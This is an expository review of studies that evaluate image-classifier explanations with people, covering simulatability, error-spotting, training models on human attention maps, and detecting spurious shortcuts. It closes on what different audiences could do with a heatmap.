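In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected 633,000 ratings of explanations in a dataset called PASTA. They took 1,000 images from four collections, which cover indoor scenes, everyday objects, monuments, and cats, dogs and cars. They explained the outputs of seven classifiers with 20 methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and six that produce lists of concepts. Five annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions.

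Four questions were about the explanation itself: whether it matched the one the annotator would give, could be trusted, was easy to understand, and could be understood by people of any background. The other two were about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. A good explanation should barely change when a slight alteration leaves the classifier's answer the same, but it should change when a strong alteration reverses the answer.

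The annotators preferred heatmaps to concept lists on every question except the one about strong alterations. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that an overlay makes changes in the explanation harder to notice. The comparison is imperfect because the concept lists came from different classifiers than most of the heatmaps. The vocabulary may also have mattered, since the concepts for monuments included "serliana", a three-part opening with an arch in the middle, and a list containing that word is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't know it.

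All 24 annotators lived in India and were 19 to 37 years old, according to a 2024 preprint of the study. They had training in deep learning and explanation methods, and met weekly with the researchers to resolve confusion. Based on the size of the dataset, each annotator would have rated about 4,400 explanations, although the preprint reports 147. With so few annotators, a bias that several of them shared could affect the whole dataset.

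The ratings were almost unrelated to faithfulness. For the question about matching the annotator's own explanation, correlations with several faithfulness measures ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. Ratings were more closely related to stability. Maps that changed a lot when the researchers added noise to the image tended to get lower ratings, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.33, perhaps because unstable maps also look messier. The preprint claims that human evaluations are especially good at assessing usefulness, but none of the six questions required annotators to do anything with the explanations.

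### Predicting the ratings, and tuning explanations to please

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a model, PASTA-score, to predict the ratings so that developers could compare explanations without recruiting people. An existing vision-language model converts each explanation into a list of numbers. It receives a heatmap as an overlay on the image and a concept list as a sentence naming the concepts. A small network then predicts the most common of the five annotators' ratings from these numbers and the class label. Its training penalizes errors in both the size of the ratings and their order.

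On new images and new explanation methods, PASTA-score's predictions agreed only moderately with people. The best version reached a weighted kappa of 0.47 on whether an explanation matched the annotator's own, compared with 0.85 for a randomly chosen annotator. On ease of understanding, the figures were 0.24 and 0.73. The human figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helped determine the most common rating. Even so, PASTA-score is a poor substitute for asking people, especially about ease of understanding.

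Kazmierczak and colleagues then used it to tune RISE, which gives more weight to the random masks that keep the class score high. They replaced the weight of each mask with

w = λ × (predicted rating) + (1 − λ) × (class score)

This is ordinary RISE when λ = 0, and the class score has no effect when λ = 1. The table gives their results for two photographs, one of a room and one of a Renaissance building.

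| λ | Room: faithfulness | Room: predicted rating | Building: faithfulness | Building: predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 4.13 | 0.069 | 2.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.087 | 4.19 | 0.073 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 4.32 | 0.067 | 3.15 |

For the room, the map's predicted rating rose by a fifth of a point, but the map lost two thirds of its faithfulness and highlighted regions that the original had not. For the building, faithfulness hardly changed. Two photographs can't show how large the loss usually is. But at λ = 1, the classifier influences the map only through the label, so a classifier that recognised the room by its furniture and one that recognised it by a watermark would get the same map.

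Using PASTA-score to choose among existing maps is safer because every candidate still comes from the classifier. When Kazmierczak and colleagues picked the highest-scoring map for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Simulatability is people's ability to predict a model's output from its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two common ways to test it. In forward simulation, people see an input with its explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, and predict the output for an altered input.

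Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test. If the heatmaps were red for every "wolf" and blue for every "husky", people could predict each output perfectly from the color without learning anything about the classifier. To do well when the maps are hidden, people have to learn a rule that they can apply to new images.

Each participant went through three training sessions. In each session, they saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, unless they were in the baseline group, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. They could look back at the training images, so the test did not depend much on memory. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the image, produced without using the classifier, in case any overlay made people pay more attention. No one saw more than one kind of map, and about 30 people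 in each group passed the screening.

The three tasks represented different reasons for wanting an explanation:

- **Finding a bias.** The classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow and grass.
- **Learning an expert's strategy.** The classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape.
- **Understanding errors.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

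The classifier was wrong on half of the dogs and foxes, so someone who named the animal correctly would match its prediction only half the time.

The measure of usefulness divides the accuracy of people trained with explanations by the accuracy of people trained without them:

Utility-K = P(person with explanations matches the classifier) / P(person without explanations matches the classifier)

K is the number of training images. After the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted the classifier's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the baseline group, so Utility-K was 84.1/62.9 = 1.34. The table gives the combined score for all three sessions, and an asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

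| Training maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

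Heatmaps helped people find the bias and learn to predict the leaf classifier, but they did not help with the fox classifier. The best method also depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for the biased classifier and among the most useful for the leaf classifier. Colin and colleagues conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results support this only weakly, since the control group did slightly better than the baseline on the leaf classifier.

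Faithfulness could not explain the pattern. The least useful methods on the first two tasks were among the best by the deletion measure, so a developer can't use a good deletion score as evidence that a map will help people. Six methods on two tasks give only twelve data points, which is too few to conclude that faithfulness is harmful.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. Location was enough for the biased classifier, because people could see that the highlighted region was snow. To test this explanation, the researchers automatically measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar, and the fox regions were very similar. The three tasks differ in many other ways, so this correlation does not isolate the cause, but it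 fits the earlier finding that a heatmap can mark the right region without showing which property the model used.

### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A user who cannot predict a classifier's output might still be able to spot its mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 crowd workers in 19 studies of 50 people each. It compared four methods on photographs of birds: Grad-CAM; BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches; ProtoPNet, which matches regions of the photograph to typical patches from its training images; and ProtoTree, which arranges such matches in a decision tree.

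In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations.

| Method | Right outputs people believed | Wrong outputs people believed | Correct class chosen when the model was right | Correct class chosen when the model was wrong |
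|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

People believed more than half of the model's wrong outputs with every explanation method. Grad-CAM helped them pick the correct class when the model was right, but they did little better than guessing when the model was wrong. They could still identify the class the model had chosen in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. The maps therefore helped people identify the model's choice more than they helped them judge whether it was correct.

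The agreement task had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much of this belief the explanations caused. Some people may tend to answer "correct" when they know little about birds. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match, which the model uses to reach its answer. Leaving this out could make a method look worse than it is. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying complicated explanations makes comparisons unfair. For example, ProtoTree's full tree had 511 decision nodes, but participants had to make only the last two decisions. This simplification could make a method look better than it is.

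HIVE also found that participants would give up accuracy to keep explanations that had barely helped them notice errors. Before they would choose a model without explanations over the one they had used, they wanted it to be, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving. When they learned their scores on the tasks, their ratings of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

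### Heatmaps or similar examples

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included the comparison that HIVE lacked. They showed 320 people a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture without using any information about the classifier.

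| What people saw besides the confidence score | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the score | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar training images helped people most with everyday photographs, and Grad-CAM heatmaps did no better than a map unrelated to the classifier. In one example, the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. The heatmap covered the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. The training images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake.

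No kind of explanation helped on dog breeds. The classifier was wrong on about two thirds of the test images, half of them because the researchers had made tiny alterations designed to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was. The three similar images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the real one, which led people to accept the wrong label.

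The result for dogs reversed when Nguyen and colleagues considered only unaltered photographs and weighted them by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. People shown similar images were then right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 50%. People shown a heatmap or only the confidence score did worse than the rule. A likely reason is that explanations generally made people more willing to accept the label, which helps when the classifier is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. The same explanation can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the mix of right and wrong outputs in an experiment.

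Maps that overlapped more with human annotations were not reliably more helpful either. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a map's overlap score and people's accuracy was never above 0.22. HIVE also found almost no correlation between such scores and people's confidence in the output.

### Why a convincing explanation can raise trust in a wrong output

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how it affects how people read heatmaps. People expect a network to recognise an object by looking at the object, so when a map highlights it, they conclude that the network used it and that the map is correct, even though the network may have used something else.

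The label encourages the same mistake about the output. Someone who reads "lorikeet" and sees a highlighted bird looks for features that fit a lorikeet, and a colourful bird has many. The map would have looked much the same with the label "bee-eater", so it gives little independent reason to believe the label, though it seems to.

A convincing explanation is evidence for an output only to the extent that right outputs get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. HIVE's figures for Grad-CAM allow a rough calculation. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an output is right are 4 to 1. People were convinced by 72.4% of right outputs and 67.2% of wrong ones. Finding an explanation convincing should therefore change the odds to

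4 × 0.724/0.672 = 4.31

or a probability of 81%. A person who feels much surer than before after seeing the map has overestimated what it shows. Explanations that look odd when the model errs, as Jin and colleagues would prefer, would widen the gap between the two percentages, but only if people can recognise the oddity. The lorikeet examples met this condition, and the dog breeds did not.

HIVE's distinction task reduces this bias by showing four explanations at once, so people have to compare them instead of looking for reasons to accept one. Colin and colleagues avoid it by measuring how well people can predict the classifier after seeing the maps, rather than whether they like them. Neither method removes the bias from ordinary use, where a person typically sees one label and one explanation.

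### Newer models and simulated users

The classifiers in these prediction and error-spotting experiments are old. Colin and colleagues used InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and Nguyen and colleagues used ResNet-34. The results are good evidence about heatmaps for such networks, but they don't show whether a written rationale from a current vision-language model would help people predict its answers. PASTA covers somewhat newer image models, but it uses only ratings.

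More recent studies have applied the prediction test to language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests models' explanations of their own behaviour, using both people and language models as predictors. *ConSim* (2025) tests concept-based explanations with training and test phases much like those of Colin and colleagues, and can replace the participants with a language model. This makes large tests much cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. If a simulated user can work out the answer from the question alone, its accuracy doesn't show whether the explanation helped. Tests with simulated users therefore need a baseline without explanations, just as tests with people do.

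### From crowd workers to experts

Crowd workers are well suited to testing whether an explanation conveys something that ordinary viewers can see, such as a classifier's reliance on snow. The tests are also cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, and a HIVE study of Grad-CAM cost $70. If a method fails such a test on everyday images, its supporters can no longer argue that its usefulness is obvious.

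The results are harder to apply to experts because what an explanation can add depends on what the person already knows. If an explanation highlights a dog's ear, a crowd worker may not know which feature of the ear distinguishes two breeds, whereas a dog breeder may need only the location. But the breeder may also recognise the breed without help and gain nothing from the explanation, so an expert could benefit either more or less than a crowd worker. Experts may also be harder to mislead with a bad explanation, but they could equally use their knowledge to find reasons to accept it.

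Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test on everyday photographs with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, while the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. Familiarity with the method evidently did not make heatmaps more helpful than similar images, though the groups were tiny. The researchers were experts in how the explanations worked, not in what the photographs showed, so they cannot stand in for radiologists. A radiologist also has a patient's history, other scans and responsibility for the outcome, while Colin and colleagues' participants earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. Only trials with professionals can show how those differences affect the use of explanations.

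## Training models to use the features people use

Heatmaps did not help people predict the fox classifier's decisions, perhaps because they show only where the evidence is. Fel, who worked on that experiment, considers another possible reason in his thesis. The models may rely on features that people don't use, which would make even an accurate explanation hard to follow. Researchers who take this view have recorded what people find important in an image and trained models to give weight to the same things.

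### Collecting human importance maps

Training a model to use the features people use requires far more annotated images than comparing its features with theirs. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected them with an online game called ClickMe. A player sees an ImageNet photograph with the object's name above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object. The game passes only the painted parts, slightly enlarged, to a neural network that classifies the object. The round ends when the network classifies it correctly or after seven seconds, and faster successes earn more points. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of the parts they painted, covering 196,499 images.

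Players usually painted the faces of animals and the distinctive parts of objects, such as wheels and cockpits. Because the score depends on the network, players might have learned what the network responds to instead of what people use. But an earlier version of the game paired two human players, and its maps correlated strongly with ClickMe's.

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise objects from the painted parts. They gave 120 people about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had painted, and the other saw parts that draw people's attention when they look at a picture without a task. The first group performed best once 40% of the ClickMe features were visible, which was 6% of the image. The second group needed the whole image. The painted parts are enough for quick recognition, although people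 with more time may also use other parts.

### Accuracy and alignment

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used these maps to compare 84 networks with people. For each image, they computed the gradient of the network's output at every pixel and took the rank correlation between this map and the average human map. People don't fully agree with one another either. When the researchers split the players at random into two halves, the halves' maps correlated at 0.66. Alignment is the first correlation divided by the second:

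alignment = ρ(network, people) / ρ(people, people)

DenseNet-121 had the highest alignment, 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its alignment was only 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks matched people no better than a single average map used for every image. That map mostly reflects the tendency of objects to be near the centre.

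Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may have surpassed people on ImageNet, or may be exploiting shortcuts in it. The heatmaps could also be partly responsible, since Bang and colleagues found that plain gradients gave much lower overlap scores than Grad-CAM on the same kind of task. But a second experiment, which used no heatmaps, found a similar trade-off. In it, 199 people and the networks had to detect animals in pictures that showed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. The BagNet matched people most closely, and more accurate networks generally matched them less closely.

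All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the trade-off may not hold for current models. Muttenthaler and colleagues later fine-tuned vision models on human similarity judgments, and their results suggest that closer agreement with people need not make a model worse. Fel's thesis also reports that robust networks, whose output can change only a limited amount when the image changes slightly, tend to have explanations closer to people's, even without training on human maps.

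### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then trained four networks to match the ClickMe maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimizes

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + L(f(x), y) + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term penalizes differences between the network's gradient map g and the human map φ. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps more at each level i, so the network has to match people on broad regions as well as fine details. z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only regions of above-average importance count. L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and the last term discourages large parameters θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the terms.

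Suppose a map has four cells. The network's values are 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the human values are 0, 0, 4 and 4. After rescaling and removing negative values, these become (0, 0, 0, 1.63) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The distance between them is √(1² + 0.63²) = 1.18. Multiplying all the network's values by ten would not change this distance, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the relative importance of the cells.

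The method raised the alignment of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 28.7% to 72.6%. The average human map, which reflects the tendency of objects to be near the centre, scored below 38%, so the ViT had learned more than that tendency. Its accuracy on ImageNet also improved by 4%. Two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, also became more aligned and more accurate, while EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. Fel and colleagues checked that their training settings alone did not make VGG16 and ResNet-50 more accurate, but they did not check this for the ViT.

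Fel and colleagues did not train the largest models of the time, such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions, and they note that these might need more human maps. They also did not test whether people could predict a harmonized network's output more accurately, which was the problem Fel set out to solve in his thesis.

### A better map or a different model

A network that trains on its own heatmaps can learn to produce better ones without changing what it relies on. Suppose a cardiomegaly classifier adds points to its score for a pacemaker. Let p be the strength of the pacemaker's signal in the image, from 0 to 1, and let the added amount be

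2 × min(1, p/0.5)

When the pacemaker signal p is below 0.5, a stronger signal adds more points to the classifier's score. Above 0.5, it always adds 2 points, so the gradient is zero. On an X-ray with p = 0.9, a gradient map is therefore blank over the pacemaker, and a penalty based on gradients has nothing to correct. The map would satisfy a radiologist even though the classifier still uses the shortcut, since removing the pacemaker would lower the score by 2.

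Fel and colleagues' test with partly visible animals can detect this, because it measures the network's output instead of its gradients. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels in much the same way as people's did, although the training had not required this. The training had therefore changed more than the ViT's heatmaps. However, the test removes the background. It shows that the ViT can recognise an animal from the parts people use, but not that it ignores the background when there is one. Shuffling the backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues did with birds, would test that.

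### Penalizing the wrong reasons

An older method only tells the model what not to use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalize a model's gradients in places that an expert has marked as irrelevant. The penalty has the form

λ Σᵢ (1 − eᵢ)(∂L/∂xᵢ)²

where L is the model's ordinary training error, xᵢ is a pixel, and eᵢ is 1 if the pixel is relevant and 0 if not. If the gradient is 0.5 at a pixel on the heart and 0.3 at a pixel on the pacemaker, the first costs nothing and the second costs 0.09λ. The harmonizer, by contrast, also specifies how importance should vary within the relevant region.

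Ross and colleagues report that models trained in this way generalized much better when conditions changed between training and testing. This is stronger evidence than an improved heatmap that the models stopped relying on the shortcut, because a model that still relied on it would fail when it no longer predicted the label. The method depends on which region the expert marks. For a smile classifier, marking only the mouth would also discourage the model from using the cheeks and eyes.

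In explanatory interactive learning, a person examines a model's explanations during training and corrects those that cite the wrong evidence. The model then trains on the corrections, so experts don't have to mark every image in advance. In one version, people comment on LIME explanations and the system turns their comments into new training examples. For instance, if a person says that the snow behind a husky is irrelevant, the system could add copies of the photograph with other backgrounds and the same label. These corrections change how the model treats later images, whereas correcting a concept in a bottleneck model changes only a single prediction.

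Adding examples also avoids the problem with gradients, because the model has to give the right answer without the snow. But a person can correct only the errors that the explanation reveals, so if the heatmap doesn't show that the model relies on snow, nobody will correct that reliance.

### Whether the human maps matter

Better accuracy doesn't prove that a model learned from human maps. Several groups had used these maps in training to improve accuracy in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human maps with random ones, and the improvements persisted. An extra penalty can make a model less dependent on patterns in the training answers, even if the penalty contains no useful information about the image.

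In response, *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) adds four objectives to ordinary training on the answers. The models receive each image as a set of detected objects, so the researchers can hide objects individually. Each object has a human importance score.

- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when it sees only the important objects.
- Uncertainty: when it sees only the unimportant objects, it should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.
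- Invariance: its explanation should give the unimportant objects an importance of zero.
- Alignment: its explanation should resemble the human one, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores.

The first two objectives constrain the model's answers, and the other two constrain its explanations. For a question about the colour of a red ball next to a chair, the model should answer "red" when given only the ball and the chair. If given only the carpet and the lamp, it should not favour any colour.

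Ying and colleagues tested the method on questions with a different mix of types than the training questions, so patterns in the training answers were less helpful. The table shows the accuracy of UpDn, an attention-based model, on these questions.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
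| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random maps | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS with random maps did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, so the improvement came from the information in the maps. LXMERT, a stronger model, showed the same pattern but gained only about one percentage point on CLEVR-XAI. Ying and colleagues also retested five earlier methods, and only one beat training without maps, and only on GQA.

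Of these "human maps", however, only those from VQA-HAT record what people did, as they sharpened parts of a blurred picture to answer a question. The CLEVR-XAI maps come from the program that generated the questions about its computer-generated scenes, and the GQA maps come from annotated scenes and the steps needed to answer each question. VisFIS beat the better of the two methods without maps by 1.9 percentage points on VQA-HAT, compared with 4.7 on CLEVR-XAI. Maps of the evidence that a question logically requires may help a model more than records of where people looked.

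VisFIS also made the explanations less plausible. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the UpDn model's explanations and the reference maps was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after VisFIS. Training on the alignment objective without the other three raised the correlation to 0.37. That model was about two percentage points less accurate than the VisFIS model on the shifted questions, so a developer who chose the model with the more plausible explanations would have chosen the less accurate one.

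Ying and colleagues analysed four million predictions and found that plausibility helped predict whether an answer was correct when the explanation was also faithful. Answers with highly faithful and highly plausible explanations were correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% when the explanations were equally faithful but very implausible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to correctness. These are correlations, but they support Jin and colleagues' objection to judging explanations by plausibility alone.

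Behavioural tests of a model's reasons are limited too, because a model can pass them without being any more likely to cope with new conditions. Ying and colleagues measured how well their models did with only the important objects, how uncertain they were without those objects, and how stable their answers were when unimportant objects changed. Across models, these scores correlated with accuracy on the shifted questions at 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16. Accuracy on ordinary questions was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86, and adding the three scores did not improve the prediction.

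### Training on radiologists' attention

Medical researchers have begun to collect attention data on a larger scale. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recruited 501 radiologists, including residents and fellows, in 71 countries to read 50,312 chest X-rays. The radiologists explained their reasoning aloud and used a cursor to trace the regions they were discussing. Unlike eye-tracking, this method misses glances that readers may not be aware of. Two readers' traces of the same X-ray had an average IoU of 0.60.

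Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on different kinds of data from the same X-rays. They tested each version on 300 X-rays, half of them normal, from each of two other collections.

| Fine-tuning data | Both collections | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 51.0% | 29.7% |
| Reasoning written by GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| Radiology reports | 50.5% | 57.7% | 43.3% |
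| Radiologists' reasoning | 52.3% | 64.3% | 40.3% |
| Radiologists' reasoning and attention | 62.7% | 66.3% | 59.0% |

Attention data raised overall accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain came from one collection, MIMIC-CXR. The main benefit there was fewer false findings on normal X-rays, where accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. On X-rays with disease, accuracy rose only from 45.3% to 49.3%.

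The model's improvement probably didn't come from looking where radiologists look. The correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' attention fell from 0.083 to −0.004 when attention data was added. Heatmaps often misrepresent what vision-language models use, so this result alone isn't conclusive. Hiding the relevant region didn't give clearer evidence of a change. The model trained on reasoning alone still reported the hidden finding in 6% of cases, and the model trained on both reasoning and attention data did so in 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Sharma and colleagues gave the models no image, every model still reported findings every time.

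Attention data had a clearer effect when the researchers gave it to models as a hint, in the form of a text description of a radiologist's search path, without any retraining. On X-rays where the original Qwen model had missed every finding, a path confined to a few central regions led it to detect 70% of what it had missed, compared with 12% for random points. For MedGemma 1.5, the figures were 76% and 41%. Random points helped less in both models, so the content of the path mattered. The hints also introduced between 0.3 and 1.2 false findings per image on normal X-rays that the models had read correctly without them.

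Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, used real eye-tracking data, which was available for only 1,711 of their 240,422 training cases. The recordings link a radiologist's gaze to what they were saying at the time. During pretraining, the model learns to match each passage of speech most strongly with the parts of the X-ray the radiologist was looking at while saying it. After pretraining, it does not need gaze data.

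The paper's largest gains, such as 12.2 percentage points in matching X-rays to reports, come from comparing the complete system with other groups' models. Adding only gaze data to the basic training produced a much smaller gain, raising the F₁ score for findings in generated reports from 0.507 to 0.522. The choice of formula for comparing the model with the gaze data mattered at least as much, shifting the complete system's score between 0.503 and 0.525.

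Neither of these training comparisons includes a model trained on random attention. Shrestha and colleagues' findings suggest that some of the gain might remain if the models were trained with random points or with gaze recorded on other patients' X-rays. Training such a control would take little effort compared with collecting the data.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who wants to correct a model's reasons first has to discover that they are wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal this. They trained classifiers on images with an artificial shortcut that marked one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In one task, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

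To confirm that a classifier used the shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images the classifier had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, they counted the classifier as reliant on the shortcut. They used classifiers with a switch rate below 10% as normal controls.

When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. To simulate a developer who does not suspect a shortcut, they compared explanations from classifiers that relied on the shortcut and normal classifiers, using images without the shortcut. None of the methods could conclusively distinguish the two kinds of classifier. For heatmaps, this is because a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag. Heatmaps also highlighted shortcuts that the classifier did not use.

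The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They saw heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced the output, or only the predictions. No type of explanation helped people detect that the classifier relied on a shortcut unless they had been told about possible shortcuts. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

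Colin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, did learn from heatmaps that a classifier relied on backgrounds. Their task was easier in one respect, because every photograph of a dog or wolf has a background, whereas a hospital tag may be missing from all the X-rays a developer inspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations differ measurably between a classifier that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't, a developer usually has only one classifier and has to notice the problem without a comparison.

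There are two ways around this difficulty during training. One is to use Ross and colleagues' penalty, which can produce several classifiers with different decision boundaries without annotations. A developer could then look for shortcuts in the images on which these classifiers disagree. The other is to penalize a classifier for using anything outside the region an expert marks. This discourages it from using a hospital tag even if nobody has thought of hospital tags, but not from using a shortcut inside the region, such as the size of the optic disc in the glaucoma classifier.

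## What people need in order to act, and images that show what would change the output

A developer who discovers that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can retrain it, but a radiologist or a birdwatcher can't, so an explanation has to help them with some other decision. Researchers often don't specify that decision. Orgad and colleagues report that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

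### What counts as an action

Orgad and colleagues call an insight actionable only if it informs decisions outside interpretability research, so a heatmap is not actionable just because it helps someone design a better heatmap method. The insight can be a finding about how the model processes its inputs, or a method that clarifies its behaviour.

Their two dimensions of actionability are concreteness, which is how precisely the work describes the action, and validation, which is how much evidence shows that the action helps. Suppose a heatmap shows that a cardiomegaly classifier responds to pacemakers. A paper that concludes "this could matter for patient safety" scores low on both dimensions. A proposal to add X-rays until pacemakers are equally common among patients with normal and enlarged hearts is concrete but untested. If the developer retrains the classifier this way and it makes fewer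 errors at another hospital, the work scores high on both. By this standard, the eye doctor's proposal after seeing TCAV scores was concrete but unvalidated.

Validation also requires a comparison with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade "on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. In the pacemaker example, the developer could have compared the classifier's error rates for patients with and without pacemakers. If that comparison would have led to the same retraining, the heatmap added little. The heatmap could still help by suggesting the comparison to someone who had not thought of pacemakers, but the experiments with unknown shortcuts give little reason to rely on this.

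David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should follow their curiosity, even when their work has no immediate use, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will produce actionable insights. Orgad and colleagues reply that the field should keep track of actionability, which they expect would increase its impact, but that not every project has to be actionable at once. One of their own examples supports Bau. Researchers who described parts of a language model as a store of keys and values recommended no particular action, but others later used that description to edit what models had learned. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund exploratory work, but it doesn't justify giving an untested heatmap to a radiologist who has to make a decision about a patient today.

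### What different people could do with one heatmap

Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences, each with different decisions to make. The table applies these categories to the heatmap on the pacemaker, with the patient as the end user.

| Audience | A decision the heatmap could prompt | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Add X-rays that break the link between pacemakers and heart size, then retrain | Evidence that the problem goes beyond one image |
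| Deployment engineer | Withhold the score for patients with pacemakers | Error rates for those patients |
| Radiologist | Disregard the score and measure the heart | The widths of the heart and chest |
| Patient | Ask whether a radiologist measured the heart | An account of the diagnosis in plain language |
| Auditor | Require separate tests on patients with pacemakers | A summary of the system's performance |

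The heatmap is most informative for the developer, who can act on the cause of the problem. An auditor can do little with a single map, because it describes one output and the auditor has to judge the whole system. The map makes no difference to a radiologist who measures every heart anyway.

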